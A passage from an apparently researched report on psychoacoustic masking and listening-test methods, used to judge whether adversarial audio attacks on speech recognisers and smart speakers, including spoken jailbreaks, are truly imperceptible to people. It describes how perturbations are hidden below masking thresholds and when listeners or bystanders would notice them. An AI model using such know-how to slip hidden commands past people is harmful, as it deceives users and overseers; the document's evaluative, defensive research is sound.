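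Next the program looks for maskers. It treats a peak in the spectrum as a tone if the peak exceeds the surrounding components by at least 7 dB. Within each critical band, it adds up the remaining energy and treats the total as a single noise. It discards any masker that falls below the threshold in quiet and keeps only the stronger of any two that lie within half a Bark of each other.

Every remaining masker gets a masking threshold of its own. For a tone of level *L* at position *z* on the Bark scale, the threshold at the tone's own frequency is

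*L* − (6.025 + 0.275 × *z*)

For a tone of 60 dB SPL at 1 kHz, where *z* is 8.5, the expression in brackets is about 8.4 dB, so the masking threshold is about 51.6 dB SPL. A noise of the same level and position would produce a higher threshold, about 56.5 dB SPL, because the model accounts for the fact that noise masks other sounds more strongly than a tone does.

Masking spreads beyond the masker's own critical band, and further towards high frequencies than low ones. For the 60 dB tone, the calculated threshold falls by 17 dB one Bark above the tone (about 1,170 Hz) and by 30 dB one Bark below it (about 840 Hz). To save computing time, the model omits masking more than 3 Bark below a masker or 8 Bark above it.

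Finally, the program combines the thresholds from all the maskers with the threshold in quiet. It can't simply add decibels, so it converts each threshold to a power, sums the powers, and converts back:

combined threshold = 10 × log₁₀(10^(*T*/10) + 10^(*M*₁/10) + 10^(*M*₂/10) + …)

where *T* is the threshold in quiet and *M*₁, *M*₂ and so on are the thresholds from the individual maskers. Two equal contributions give a result 3 dB higher than either alone. Some other models just take the larger of the two limits, as *A Psychoacoustic Quality Criterion for Path-Traced Sound Propagation* does, which makes a difference of at most 3 dB when there is one masker.

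At 1 kHz, the threshold in quiet is so far below 51.6 dB SPL that it adds almost nothing to the sum. At 4 kHz, the 1 kHz tone is more than 8 Bark away and is left out of the sum, so only the threshold in quiet, −3.4 dB SPL, remains. The model therefore predicts that a listener would not hear a 45 dB SPL noise right beside the tone in frequency but could hear a 5 dB SPL tone at 4 kHz.

Other rules give thresholds quite different from 51.6 dB for the same tone. Painter and Spanias describe a common alternative for tones masking noise that would put the threshold at about 37 dB SPL, much closer to the result of the experiment in which a tone masked noise 24 dB below it. *Psychoacoustic Models for Perceptual Audio Coding* (Herre and Dick, 2019) reviews later models whose designers assume, as a worst case, that a sound masks only what is at least 29 dB weaker, which would give 31 dB SPL. The three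 estimates span about 20 dB.

MPEG-1 encoders can tolerate the generous figure partly because they don't use it directly. They divide the spectrum into 32 bands and apply the lowest masking threshold in each band, which may be far below the peak beside the tone. Treating that peak as the limit of human hearing relies on the model more heavily than its designers did.

### Masking before and after a sound

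A loud sound can also mask quieter sounds just after it ends and just before it begins. According to Painter and Spanias, significant masking lasts 50 to 300 milliseconds after the loud sound ends, depending on its strength and duration. Masking before a sound tends to last only 1 or 2 milliseconds. It happens because the ear and brain take time to process sound, and a strong sound can overtake a weak one that arrived earlier.

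A sound can mask another that comes just before it, but this effect weakens very quickly as the gap between them grows. In one study, the threshold for hearing a sound 2 milliseconds before the masker began was 25 dB lower than the threshold while the masker was playing. Researchers disagree about the longest gap at which masking still occurs. The amount they measure also depends heavily on listeners' training, so an experienced listener may hear a sound that a first-time volunteer would miss.

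When an encoder processes a slice of music containing a sudden drumbeat, the coding noise spreads across the whole slice, including the silence before the beat. Listeners may then hear a faint smear ahead of the drum, called a pre-echo, which compression engineers encountered early on. Model 1 calculates only simultaneous masking within each slice, so encoders need additional methods to control pre-echoes.

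Speech contains many pauses. When the woman finishes her question about Leeds, her last word may mask the hiss for a fraction of a second. After that, only the threshold in quiet and any other noise in the room limit whether a person can hear the hiss.

### What the model takes for granted

Masking models estimate what an average listener can hear. Herre and Dick describe a sound below the masking threshold as inaudible "for the average listener", so some people will hear sounds that the model counts as masked. Slight excess noise in a music file may annoy a few customers with sharp hearing, but one such listener might be enough to expose an attack that is claimed to be imperceptible.

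The designers also had to guess how loudly people would play their music. They usually match the lowest point of the threshold curve, near 4 kHz, to the smallest signal that a digital file can represent. Painter and Spanias consider this a conservative choice for quiet to moderate listening. But this convention varies. The annex that Baldussi reproduces sets the maximum at 96 dB SPL, while Painter and Spanias use about 90.

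The model also leaves out the loudspeaker. Herre and Dick point out that small loudspeakers in phones can reproduce frequencies unevenly and add distortion, which may change which sounds mask others. For instance, if a phone plays a voice's low frequencies weakly, they mask other sounds less. Because of such uncertainties, practical encoders often avoid exploiting masking to the full.

Where sounds come from also matters, because listeners use both ears to separate sounds in different places. Herre and Dick describe how a singer in the centre of a stereo recording may fail to mask coding noise that seems to come from the far left and right, an effect that a single-channel calculation would miss.

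Model 1 adds up the masking from separate tones and noises as though each acted independently. Painter and Spanias report evidence that such calculations may hold only when the masker covers at least as wide a range of frequencies as the sound it is supposed to mask. A more basic problem is that a listener hears one combined sound, not the carrier and the perturbation separately. For example, two tones that differ by a few hertz produce a slow throbbing in loudness called beats. A person might notice the throbbing without hearing the weaker tone as a separate sound.

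Herre and Dick say that models for compression do not need to be perfect, and that the usual ones represent only a small subset of what scientists know about hearing. Herre and colleagues explain that when a file is too small to keep all the noise below the masking threshold, the aim is to make the noise minimally objectionable to listeners, even though it may be audible.

Some later uses treat the masking threshold as a stricter boundary than MPEG-1 did. *An efficient and perceptually motivated auditory neural encoding and decoding algorithm*, a 2019 paper on preparing sound for neural networks, discards every component below the threshold, whereas MPEG-1 may treat some of them as only partly masked and store them with fewer bits. Discarding them all may be reasonable for a program that needs to process less data, but the threshold is still an estimate for the average ear, so some people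 may hear the difference.

### What happens when someone turns up the volume

Suppose a recording contains a 1 kHz tone that reaches the listener at 60 dB SPL, along with two much fainter sounds. One is a noise at 45 dB SPL, right beside the tone in frequency and below the calculated masking threshold of 51.6 dB SPL. The other is a 4 kHz tone at −10 dB SPL, below the threshold in quiet of −3.4 dB SPL. According to the model, the listener hears neither.

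If she turns up the volume by 20 dB, every part of the recording becomes 20 dB stronger. The main tone reaches 80 dB SPL, and the noise beside it reaches 65. The masking threshold next to the tone also rises by 20 dB, to 71.6, so the noise remains masked. The threshold in quiet depends on her ears, not the volume, so it stays at −3.4 dB SPL. The 4 kHz tone now reaches 10 dB SPL, more than 13 dB above that threshold, so she can hear it.

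Turning up a recording can also reveal sounds that noise in the room was masking. If a refrigerator's hum drowns out the hiss in a recording, raising the volume makes the hiss louder but not the hum. Moving to a quieter room can make the hiss audible too.

The effect of volume on masking also varies with frequency. In the model, raising the 1 kHz tone by 20 dB raises the masking threshold by only 12 dB one Bark below the tone, but by 26 dB three Bark above it. Turning up the volume could therefore make a sound just below the tone in frequency audible, and a sound well above it harder to hear. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain, because Herre and Dick say that the spread of masking towards lower frequencies hardly depends on level, though they agree that the spread towards higher frequencies does.

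The manager might therefore miss a sound in the supplier's recording when she plays it softly on her laptop, then hear it when she replays a mumbled passage through headphones at a higher volume.

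## How can a listening test show that a sound goes undetected?

A researcher could test whether people can hear the hiss behind the woman's question about Leeds by playing the clip to volunteers and asking whether they heard a hiss. Their answers would depend on both their hearing and how readily they say yes.

### Separating hearing from willingness to say yes

Signal detection theory lets researchers measure these two influences separately. They assume that each clip gives the listener some evidence of a hiss. The amount varies from one playing to the next because of noise in the room and in the nervous system, so an untouched clip sometimes seems hissy and an altered one sometimes seems clean. The listener says yes whenever the evidence passes a personal cut-off, called the criterion.

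The researcher mixes altered and original clips at random and records two rates. The hit rate *H* is the share of altered clips to which the listener says yes. The false-alarm rate *F* is the share of originals to which she says yes. Her sensitivity, written d′ and pronounced "dee-prime", is

d′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

where *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve, so that *z*(50%) is 0 and *z*(84%) is about 1. A d′ of 0 means that she can't tell the two kinds of clip apart. If she becomes more willing to say yes, both rates rise and d′ stays about the same.

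These three invented listeners have equally good hearing:

| Listener | Says yes to altered clips | Says yes to originals | d′ | Correct answers, with equal numbers of each clip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 84% | 50% | 1.0 | 67% |
| Balanced | 69% | 31% | 1.0 | 69% |
| Cautious | 16% | 2.3% | 1.0 | 57% |

A researcher who tested only cautious people and counted only their hits might conclude that the hiss was nearly inaudible. Making listeners choose which of two clips has the hiss largely avoids this problem. In theory, all three people in the table would then be right about 76% of the time.

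### What each kind of test measures

| Test | What the listener does | What it mainly measures | Can it support a claim of undetectability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABX | Hears A and B, then decides which one X matches | Whether any difference is detectable | Yes, with enough trials and listeners |
| Hidden reference | Compares two clips with a known original and grades both | Whether a small difference is detectable, and how annoying it is | Yes, on the same conditions |
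| Same or different | Says whether two clips are identical | Detection mixed with bias | Yes, if the analysis separates the two |
| Rating scale | Grades the quality of a clip | Opinion of quality | No |
| MUSHRA | Grades several versions of a clip side by side | Moderate differences in quality | No |
| Transcription | Writes down the words | Understanding | No |

An advantage of ABX is that listeners don't need to know what to listen for. They can use any difference between the clips, including one the researcher never thought of. Researchers have used the format to test near-ultrasound. But ABX is harder than choosing between two clips, because listeners have to remember A and B while judging X. Under a standard model of the comparison, someone with a d′ of 1 would be right only about 60% of the time, so listeners who score near 50% may hear the difference better than their scores indicate.

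The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telecommunications standards, recommends a hidden-reference test for very small flaws in broadcast sound. In the ITU's *Methods for the subjective assessment of small impairments in audio systems* (2015), known as BS.1116, the listener can switch freely between three clips. A is always the original. One of B and C is the original again and the other is the altered version, but neither the listener nor the experimenter knows which is which. She grades B and C against A, from 5.0 for "imperceptible" down to 1.0 for "very annoying". The researcher then subtracts the hidden original's grade from the altered clip's. If she can't tell them apart, her errors fall in both directions, so the differences average about zero.

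Same-or-different tests are easy to run, but their results are easy to misread. In *On the Robustness of Non-Intrusive Speech Quality Model by Adversarial Examples*, Lin, Tseng and Tsao (2022) altered recordings to mislead software that predicts speech quality. They had 35 people each judge 30 pairs of clips, 21 with one altered clip and nine with identical clips. Everyone got between 8 and 17 answers right. The researchers compared these scores with the 15 expected from random guessing and concluded that the alterations were probably imperceptible.

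However, people who hear no difference are likely to answer "identical" instead of guessing at random, and someone who always did so would score 9. A listener who heard eight of the 21 alterations and answered "identical" to everything else would score 17, the highest score in the study. By the researchers' standard she would count as guessing, although she had heard more than a third of the alterations. A more persuasive result is that no more than 10 of the 35 people called any one pair "different", and one of the two pairs that 10 people called "different" was identical. Comparing how often each listener said "different" to altered and to identical pairs would have been a better test of whether anyone could hear the alterations.

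Rating scales can't show that a sound goes undetected, because people can hear a difference without minding it. The best-known scale comes from another ITU recommendation, P.800, which covers telephone speech. Listeners typically grade each clip from 1 to 5, and researchers average the grades into a mean opinion score.

MUSHRA, short for "multi stimulus test with hidden reference and anchor", has a similar limitation. Listeners compare several versions of a clip with the original and grade each from 0 to 100. The versions include a hidden copy of the original and "anchors", which are deliberately degraded to show whether people are using the scale sensibly. ITU's *Method for the subjective assessment of intermediate quality level of audio systems* (2015), known as BS.1534, sets out the rules. ITU intends the method for audio with significant flaws and warns that the results may be invalid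 if most scores fall between 80 and 100, which is where an undetectable alteration should score. A listener can also hear a difference clearly, think it trivial and give the altered clip 95. Recruiting more people, as one study did with 355, makes the average more precise, but the scores still measure quality rather than whether listeners can detect a difference.

Transcription is further still from detection, since Lepori and Firestone's listeners recognised speech in clips that hardly anyone had been able to write down.

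### Why a score near chance is weak evidence

Suppose that a listener detects an alteration on a fraction *d* of trials and guesses on the rest. In a test with two possible answers, half her guesses will be right, so

accuracy = *d* + (1 − *d*) / 2 = 0.5 + *d* / 2

Someone who detects the alteration one time in ten and otherwise guesses will be right 55% of the time, which is hard to distinguish in a short test from the 50% expected from guessing alone.

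Hydrogenaudio Knowledgebase, a wiki for audio enthusiasts, describes a common ABX practice in which one listener does 16 trials and must get at least 13 right before anyone concludes that she heard a difference. Someone purely guessing would manage that only about 1% of the time, so the rule protects well against imaginary differences, but it protects much less well against missing real ones. A listener who detects the alteration on half the trials and guesses on the rest would fall short of 13 about 60% of the time. If she detects it on only a tenth of trials, that rises to about 97%. Sixteen trials is a reasonable compromise because listeners tire, but a score below 13 is not a reason to call a sound inaudible.

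In the 1980s, the psychologist Les Leventhal argued in the magazine Stereophile that short listening tests judged at the usual 5% significance level are likely to dismiss audible differences as inaudible. This risk grows as the number of trials falls and as the difference becomes harder to hear. His *Type 1 and Type 2 Errors in the Statistical Analysis* (1986) discusses how testers could adjust both this risk and the opposite one, of concluding that listeners heard a difference when they were only guessing.

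The dispute over "high-resolution" music, which stores more detail than a CD, shows how large a listening test may need to be. *A Meta-Analysis of High Resolution Audio Perceptual Evaluation* (Reiss, 2016) combined 18 experiments with over 400 participants and more than 12,500 trials. Listeners were right 52.3% of the time, according to Scientific American's *Human Ears Can Hear Better-Than-CD Quality (Just Barely)*. If that figure is correct, a single experiment would need roughly 2,900 trials for an 80% chance of finding the effect at the 5% level, so one of ordinary size could not have settled the dispute. Whether the effect exists is still disputed, because some critics thought the studies were cherry-picked, as Stereophile's *Hi-Rez Audio Distinguished in Blind Testing* reports.

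Listeners may also score at chance because the headphones were poor, the room was noisy or nobody was concentrating, and more trials won't fix that. In BS.1116, ITU does not accept a "null" result until the researchers have shown that their experiment was sensitive enough. One way is to mix in flaws that earlier research has shown experts can detect but other people can't. If the listeners catch these but not the alteration under test, that is evidence that they can't hear it. If any of them miss the known flaws, ITU says the researchers should replace those listeners and run the experiment again.

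### Testing for equivalence

In an ordinary significance test, the researcher assumes that listeners are guessing and looks for evidence that they aren't. That is the wrong starting assumption for showing that a sound goes undetected, because a small or careless experiment is more likely to miss such evidence. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) recommends equivalence testing instead. The researcher first decides how large an effect would have to be to matter, then assumes that the effect is at least that large and tries to disprove it. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) is a practical guide to the method and includes a spreadsheet for the calculations.

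The usual procedure is to run two one-sided tests, one for each direction. Tomek and colleagues explain that at the 5% level this means checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the chosen limits. In a listening test the upper limit matters most. The lower limit covers the unusual case in which people hear a difference but consistently mislabel it.

Say the researcher decides that detection on fewer than 10% of trials would not matter. The upper limit on accuracy is then 55%. If listeners turn out to be right exactly 50% of the time over *n* trials, the top of the confidence interval is about

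0.5 + 1.645 × √(0.25 / *n*)

With 100 trials this comes to 58%, so the listeners could still be detecting the sound about 16% of the time. It takes about 270 trials to bring it down to 55%. And 270 is enough only if the score is no higher than 50%. Since luck pushes a guesser's score above 50% about half the time, a sound that really is undetectable would fail this test about as often as it passed. A careful researcher plans for more trials:

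| Detection rate to rule out | Accuracy at that rate | Trials needed if the score is exactly 50% | Trials needed for an 80% chance of ruling it out if everyone is guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60% | 70 | 155 |
| 10% | 55% | 270 | 620 |
| 5% | 52.5% | 1,080 | 2,470 |
| 1% | 50.5% | 27,100 | 61,800 |

These figures cover only the upper limit. Ruling out a detection rate half as large takes four times as many trials, so listening tests alone are unlikely to show that a sound is detected less than 1% of the time.

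The acceptable margin depends on how the attacker would use the sound. Tomek and colleagues say there is no universal rule and ask researchers to state their limits prominently and justify them. A 10% chance of detection may be low enough for an attacker who plays a recording once to one person. If 20 people hear the recording and each independently has a 10% chance of detecting the sound, the probability that at least one does is 88%.

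### One listener with sharp ears

An average can also conceal a person who hears the sound every time. Suppose 32 people take an ABX test, and 31 of them guess while one is always right. The expected mean accuracy is

(31 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 32 ≈ 0.516

If each person does 20 trials, the group's expected score is 330 out of 640. The upper end of the confidence interval is then about 54.8%, so the group passes an equivalence test with a limit of 55%, even though one member heard the alteration in all 20 trials. The average detection rate is below 10%, but it would be a mistake to conclude that each listener's rate is.

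The remedy is to report every listener's score. A guesser has less than one chance in a million of getting 20 out of 20, so a listener with that score would stand out. Lower scores are harder to interpret. If 32 guessers each do 16 trials, there is about a 29% chance that at least one will get 13 or more right. Researchers should retest any listener with such a score, because a lucky guesser will probably drop back towards 50% and someone who can hear the sound won't.

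Throwing the high scorer out as an outlier would be a serious error. ITU's BS.1116 says that excluding people because they disagree with the average is "never justifiable". It does allow researchers to exclude people who show no ability to hear the flaws, which makes sense when the aim is to find problems with broadcasting equipment.

If all 32 listeners in a test fail to hear a sound, up to about 9% of the population could still be able to hear it, at 95% confidence. Testing more listeners can lower this figure, but running more trials with the same listeners cannot. A million viewers of a video would include many thousands of people with unusually good hearing, and one of them might notice the sound and post a comment about it.

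### Who listens, and on what equipment

Hearing varies so much with age that a test on middle-aged volunteers is weak evidence of what teenagers can hear. Researchers can check their listeners' hearing with an audiogram, the chart from an ordinary hearing test, but this normally covers only 250 Hz to 8 kHz. One listener may hear a 16 kHz tone well while another with the same perfect audiogram hears nothing.

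Practice can also improve detection. For BS.1116, ITU calls for only expert listeners and has them study all the test material beforehand, preferably in small groups so that they can point out flaws to each other. It says this preparation can turn some people who start with little ability into experts for the purposes of the test. In the experiments on high-resolution music where listeners were trained first, accuracy was about 60%, according to Scientific American, compared with 52.3% overall. By the formula above, that corresponds to detection in about 20% of trials, compared with about 5% overall.

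ITU cautions that results from expert panels are not primarily meant to describe the general public. An expert may hear a hiss that an ordinary family would miss. This makes expert panels useful for testing a claim of undetectability, because if trained people can't find the alteration with the original beside it, untrained people with similar hearing are unlikely to. If experts do hear it, the test doesn't show whether the family would. ITU finds that about 20 listeners are often enough in a tightly controlled test, but advises recruiting more when the flaws are close to undetectable.

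BS.1116 also requires a very quiet room and loudspeakers that reproduce sound evenly from 40 Hz to 16 kHz. Equipment that meets this standard would need further checks before it could be used to test near-ultrasound, which lies above that range. The ITU notes that headphones expose some flaws better and loudspeakers expose others, so researchers should try both before choosing. They also need to keep sessions to 20 or 30 minutes, with rests at least as long, because tired listeners miss things.

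Researchers lose most of this control in online tests. A volunteer might be listening on a laptop beside a busy road, at a volume the researcher doesn't know. Such conditions tend to hide faint sounds, so hearing a sound is stronger evidence than failing to hear it. Poor headphones could hardly explain why Lepori and Firestone's online listeners recognised hidden speech, but they might have fully explained scores at chance. Online tests can therefore show that people can hear an attack, and how it sounds on everyday devices, but a claim that nobody can hear it needs a laboratory test.

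### People who are busy with something else

Listeners in these tests are searching for a difference, while a family at home with a smart speaker may be watching a film. People who are concentrating on one thing can miss even an obvious sound, an effect psychologists call inattentional deafness.

For *Gorillas we have missed*, Dalton and Fraenkel recorded two women in one conversation and two men in another, as all four prepared for a party. Halfway through, another man walked through the room repeating "I'm a gorilla" for 19 seconds. Of 20 people told to follow the women's conversation, 14 (70%) did not report the gorilla when the researchers asked if they had heard anything unusual. Of 20 told to follow the men's conversation, two (10%) missed it. Almost everyone heard it on a second playing, when they were listening for anything odd.

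In a second experiment, the researchers moved the gorilla to the women's side of the room, and 55% of those following the women still missed it. These percentages are rough because each group had only 20 people. The 95% confidence interval for the 70% runs from about 46% to 88%. Two of the 14 people who missed the gorilla said, when asked a second question, that they had noticed an extra voice, which might be enough to make a family suspicious.

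Demanding work can have the same effect. *The unnoticed zoo*, by Utz, Knauss and Carbon (2022), describes a flight-simulator study in which eight of 14 pilots failed to detect an alarm while landing in difficult winds. *The Role of Cognitive and Perceptual Loads in Inattentional Deafness* found that people in a simulated air-traffic task missed 2% of alarms when they only had to listen, 29% when they also had few planes to guide, and 46% when they had many.

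People who don't report a sound may have heard it and then forgotten it, or felt too unsure to mention it. Raveh and Lavie (2014), in *Load-induced inattentional deafness*, tested this by measuring d′, which separates sensitivity to a sound from willingness to report it. Their volunteers searched for a letter on a screen while listening for a brief tone in noise. They detected 82% of the tones during an easy search and 45% during a hard one. Average d′ fell from 3.36 to 1.34, so the harder search had reduced their sensitivity, and caution alone could not explain the missed tones. In a second experiment people responded to the tone before the letter, which left little time to forget, and d′ still fell, from 3.22 to 1.79. Unlike these volunteers, a family would not know that a sound was coming.

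Researchers disagree about which kinds of task cause the effect. Raveh and Lavie found the effect when they made the search harder by using letters that looked more alike, but adding aircraft to watch made no significant difference in the air-traffic study. Utz and colleagues also cite four experiments in which a harder listening task did not make people more likely to miss an unexpected sound.

Because people can miss sounds they aren't attending to, an attack may succeed even if listeners easily detect its sound in a laboratory ABX test. But an attacker can't count on inattention. In Dalton and Fraenkel's first experiment, 30% of the people following the women reported the gorilla. If four people in a room each had an independent 30% chance of noticing a sound, the chance that at least one would notice it would be 76%. Sounds that resemble what people are already attending to are also easier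 to notice, as the group following the men showed.

Testing whether a sound goes unnoticed requires a different experiment from ABX. The researcher gives people an ordinary task, such as following the plot of a film, and plays the altered soundtrack to half of them and the original to the rest. Afterwards she asks everyone whether anything seemed odd. Each person can give only one useful answer, because once asked, they will listen for odd sounds. If 20% of each group reported something odd, she would need nearly 90 people per group to rule out a 10-point increase caused by the alteration. She should also record what people do during the film, since someone who pauses it to ask about a noise has interrupted the attack, even if he has forgotten the noise by the end.

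## Do calculated limits agree with what listeners report?

A strict listening test needs volunteers, a quiet room and often hundreds of trials, but software can compare an altered recording with its original in seconds. Many researchers who study attacks therefore report calculated scores alongside listeners' answers, and some report only the scores.

### What the common scores measure

The simplest score is the largest change to any single sample, written L∞. A 16-bit audio file stores each sample as a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. If an alteration changes some samples by 300 and none by more, its L∞ is 300, regardless of its frequency or how many samples it affects. In a one-second clip with 16,000 samples, a click that changes one sample by 3,000 has ten times the L∞ of a hiss that changes every sample by 300, although the hiss has 160 times the energy. Researchers took the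 measure from work on images, where a small enough L∞ leaves a picture looking the same. Qin, Carlini and colleagues point out in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (2019) that this does not carry over to sound.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the average power of the carrier with that of the perturbation:

SNR in dB = 10 × log₁₀(power of carrier / power of perturbation)

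At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the carrier has 100 times the power of the perturbation, and at 30 dB it has 1,000 times. The ratio does not account for the frequency of the sound. Because researchers usually average over the whole clip, a loud sentence can produce a good ratio even if there is an obvious hiss in the pauses.

The mel-cepstral distance compares the broad shapes of two spectra. Software cuts both recordings into short slices and describes each slice's spectrum with a few numbers called cepstral coefficients, on a frequency scale that roughly follows how people hear pitch. If the coefficients are *c*₁, *c*₂ and so on for a slice of the original, and *c*′₁, *c*′₂ and so on for the altered version, then

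distance in dB = (10 / ln 10) × √(2 × [(*c*₁ − *c*′₁)² + (*c*₂ − *c*′₂)² + …])

Speech engineers average this over all slices, mostly to judge how closely an artificial voice matches a recorded one. A faint whistle may hardly affect the result, because it barely changes the broad shape of the spectrum.

PESQ (perceptual evaluation of speech quality) predicts the opinion score listeners would give to telephone speech, on a scale from about −0.5 to 4.5. ITU's *Perceptual evaluation of speech quality (PESQ)* (2001) describes it as a method for narrow-band telephone networks and the codecs that compress speech. Attack studies still use PESQ, although ITU withdrew it in January 2024 and refers readers to a successor, *Perceptual objective listening quality prediction* (2018).

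STOI, or short-time objective intelligibility, predicts how well people will understand speech, on a scale from 0 to 1. It compares how the sound in each frequency band rises and falls over a fraction of a second in a clean recording and a degraded one. Researchers developed it for noisy speech and for software meant to reduce the noise.

| Score | Better when | Built to measure | Closest of the five claims |
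|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | lower | Largest difference between two lists of numbers | none |
| SNR | higher | Noise added by equipment | none |
| Mel-cepstral distance | lower | Match between artificial and recorded voices | none |
| PESQ | higher | Quality of telephone speech | acceptable quality |
| STOI | higher | Intelligibility of noisy or processed speech | recognisable carrier |

None of these scores was designed to predict whether a listener can tell two clips apart. *GRM* (2026), a study of spoken jailbreaks, reports a PESQ of about 3.1 and an STOI of about 0.98 for its altered speech. Those values suggest that people would understand the carrier and tolerate the sound, but they don't establish whether anyone would notice the alteration.

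### Two perturbations with the same ratio

Suppose a listener in a silent room hears the carrier, a steady 1 kHz tone, at 60 dB SPL. One altered version adds a narrow band of noise at 25 dB SPL, very close to the tone in frequency. Another adds a 4 kHz tone at 25 dB SPL instead.

| | Noise beside the carrier | Tone at 4 kHz |
|---|---|---|
| Level of the carrier | 60 dB SPL | 60 dB SPL |
| Level of the perturbation | 25 dB SPL | 25 dB SPL |
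| SNR | 35 dB | 35 dB |
| Lowest level the average listener detects | at least 31 dB SPL | −3.4 dB SPL |
| Predicted result | inaudible | audible, by about 28 dB |

The 31 dB SPL limit comes from the most cautious masking rule that engineers use, and the other rules give higher limits. The carrier masks the noise but not the 4 kHz tone, although both have the same SNR.

If the listener turned the volume down by 30 dB, the 4 kHz tone would fall just below her threshold in quiet, but the SNR would still be 35 dB.

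Audio engineers have also long used real music to show that SNR alone does not determine how noise sounds. *13dB Miracle* (Slaney, 2025) preserves a demonstration by JJ Johnston and Karlheinz Brandenburg in which noise at a constant SNR of 13 dB sounds very different depending on where it lies in frequency and time. *Binaural Unmasking*, an AudioLabs Erlangen tutorial on hearing with two ears, adds noise to speech at one SNR, with the noise either identical in both ears or inverted in one. Inverting it lowers the masking threshold, so the noise is easier to hear.

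A fixed limit on SNR is therefore a poor test of imperceptibility. *SirenAttack* (2019) cites a rule from the recording industry's international federation that imperceptible noise must be at least 20 dB weaker than the original. The 4 kHz tone in the example is 15 dB weaker than that rule requires and is still easy to hear. *TransferBreaker* (2026) measured an SNR of 27 dB, an STOI of 0.97 and a PESQ of 3.0 on about four hours of altered Polish speech. The paper describes the perturbation as a steady background hiss and acknowledges that people may hear it faintly in the pauses between words.

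### What listeners heard below the masking threshold

The masking threshold depends on frequency and on the carrier, so it should match listeners' answers better than SNR does. Two studies tested this on people in the years when attackers targeted speech recognisers.

For *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues asked 22 people wearing headphones in a soundproofed chamber to write down the words in original and altered recordings. The word error rate, which counts wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words spoken, was 12.59% for the originals and 12.61% for the altered versions. Nobody transcribed the hidden command, and nobody recognised the perturbation as speech when it was played alone. None of the listeners spoke English as a first language, so native speakers might have caught more.

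Schönherr and colleagues then ran a MUSHRA test, in which 30 people graded several versions of speech, music and birdsong against the original. They excluded three people who failed to pick out the best or worst version often enough. The others gave significantly higher grades to versions shaped by the masking threshold than to a version made without it, but they usually graded the original higher still. In one of the nine comparisons, which used a recording of birdsong, the altered versions often scored about as well as the original.

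These results are good evidence that the carrier stayed recognisable and that nobody understood the command. They are also evidence that the alterations were detectable, since people who had the original could usually hear a change. Schönherr and colleagues rightly reply that a victim would not normally have the original. The alterations may well go unnoticed in practice, but neither of their tests measured whether they do.

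Qin and colleagues used the strict standard, under which an alteration is imperceptible if people cannot tell it from the original. They recruited 80 online workers, told them to wear headphones, and removed three who got obvious questions wrong. Some workers heard one clip at a time and said whether it contained any noise. Others heard an original and an altered version and picked the more natural one, or said whether two clips were identical. The researchers tested two kinds of clip shaped by the masking threshold, one for delivery as a file and one meant to survive playback in a room.

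| Listeners' answers | Clips not meant for playback | Clips meant for playback |
|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in untouched clips | 19% | 6% |
| Heard noise in altered clips | 23% | 83% |
| Picked the original from a pair | 66% | 89% |
| Called the original and altered clips different | 24% | 71% |

The clips not meant for playback did well on the first question. The gap between 23% and 19% was not statistically significant, and listeners heard noise in 66% of clips from an earlier attack that had not used masking. But the new clips did not meet the researchers' own definition. Listeners picked the original 66% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the versions apart. By the formula for two-choice tests, that corresponds to detection in about a third of comparisons. Listeners also called two identical clips different 15% of the time, so the 24% for altered clips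 includes many false alarms.

Even on the first question, a non-significant result does not show that the altered clips sounded as clean as the originals. If the researchers split the workers and clips evenly, each percentage is based on fewer than 180 judgements. The 90% confidence interval for the four-point gap then runs from roughly −3 to 11 points, so the data are consistent with an alteration that made one more listener in ten hear noise.

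The 66% in Qin's experiment is more informative than the 23% because the workers listened online. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) argues that testing claims of imperceptibility requires a soundproof chamber and controlled headphones. That study also used online workers, but only to check the weaker claim that its audio was plausible.

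### Why playback in a room made such a difference

The main reason for the 83% is that a perturbation has to be stronger to work when played aloud in a room. Echoes distort the sound on its way to the microphone. When Qin and colleagues simulated this distortion, none of the clips made for direct delivery still worked, while clips meant for playback worked about half the time. The researchers report that larger perturbations worked in more rooms but were easier to hear.

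They balanced staying below the masking threshold against the attack's success, so part of the perturbation could exceed the threshold when the two goals conflicted. The masking model would predict that people could hear that part. The 83% therefore shows that using a masking threshold to make a sound doesn't ensure that the sound stays below it. It is much weaker evidence that the threshold was wrong.

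Listeners heard noise in only 6% of untouched clips in this experiment, against 19% in the earlier one. Qin and colleagues think the untouched clips seemed cleaner because people had just heard others that were obviously noisy. This widens the gap between 83% and 6% but can't account for most of it. Those rates give a d′ of about 2.5. With the earlier false-alarm rate of 19%, d′ would still be 1.8, compared with about 0.1 for the clips not meant for playback.

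Masking did help somewhat. Without it, listeners heard noise in every clip meant for playback.

*An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) reports a similar pattern from an online survey of 25 of the researchers' colleagues and friends, most of them under 30. Listeners called 82% of original clips clean. For altered clips not meant for playback, the figure was 36% with masking and 14% without. For clips meant for playback with masking, it was 6%, and nobody judged any of those identical to the original. In the main test in a real office, no clip produced the intended transcript, including the clips whose changes were easiest to hear.

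Their results also show that SNR can disagree with listeners' judgements. Among clips not meant for playback, those with perturbations shaped by masking had an average SNR of 7 dB, compared with 23 dB for those made without masking, so the masked perturbation had about 37 times as much power relative to the speech. Listeners still called the masked version clean more than twice as often and ranked it higher for quality. But when either version was paired with the original, they could pick out the original 80% of the time.

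The two studies differ on how suspicious masked audio sounds when heard by itself. Qin's listeners heard noise in nearly the same share of altered and untouched clips, while Ettenhofer and colleagues found a gap of 46 points. The two teams attacked different recognisers and asked slightly different questions, so the cause of the disagreement is unclear. Knowing only that an attack used masking is therefore not enough to predict how suspicious it will sound.

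More recent work has narrowed but not closed the gap for sounds played in a room. *Hearing Without Noticing* reports that 55.6% of 200 participants took its altered music for benign audio, over 20% better than earlier methods. Since the other 44.4% did not, someone in a living room with several people could easily object. Zhang and colleagues also used masking for T-SemAttack, although they did not aim to make its noise imperceptible.

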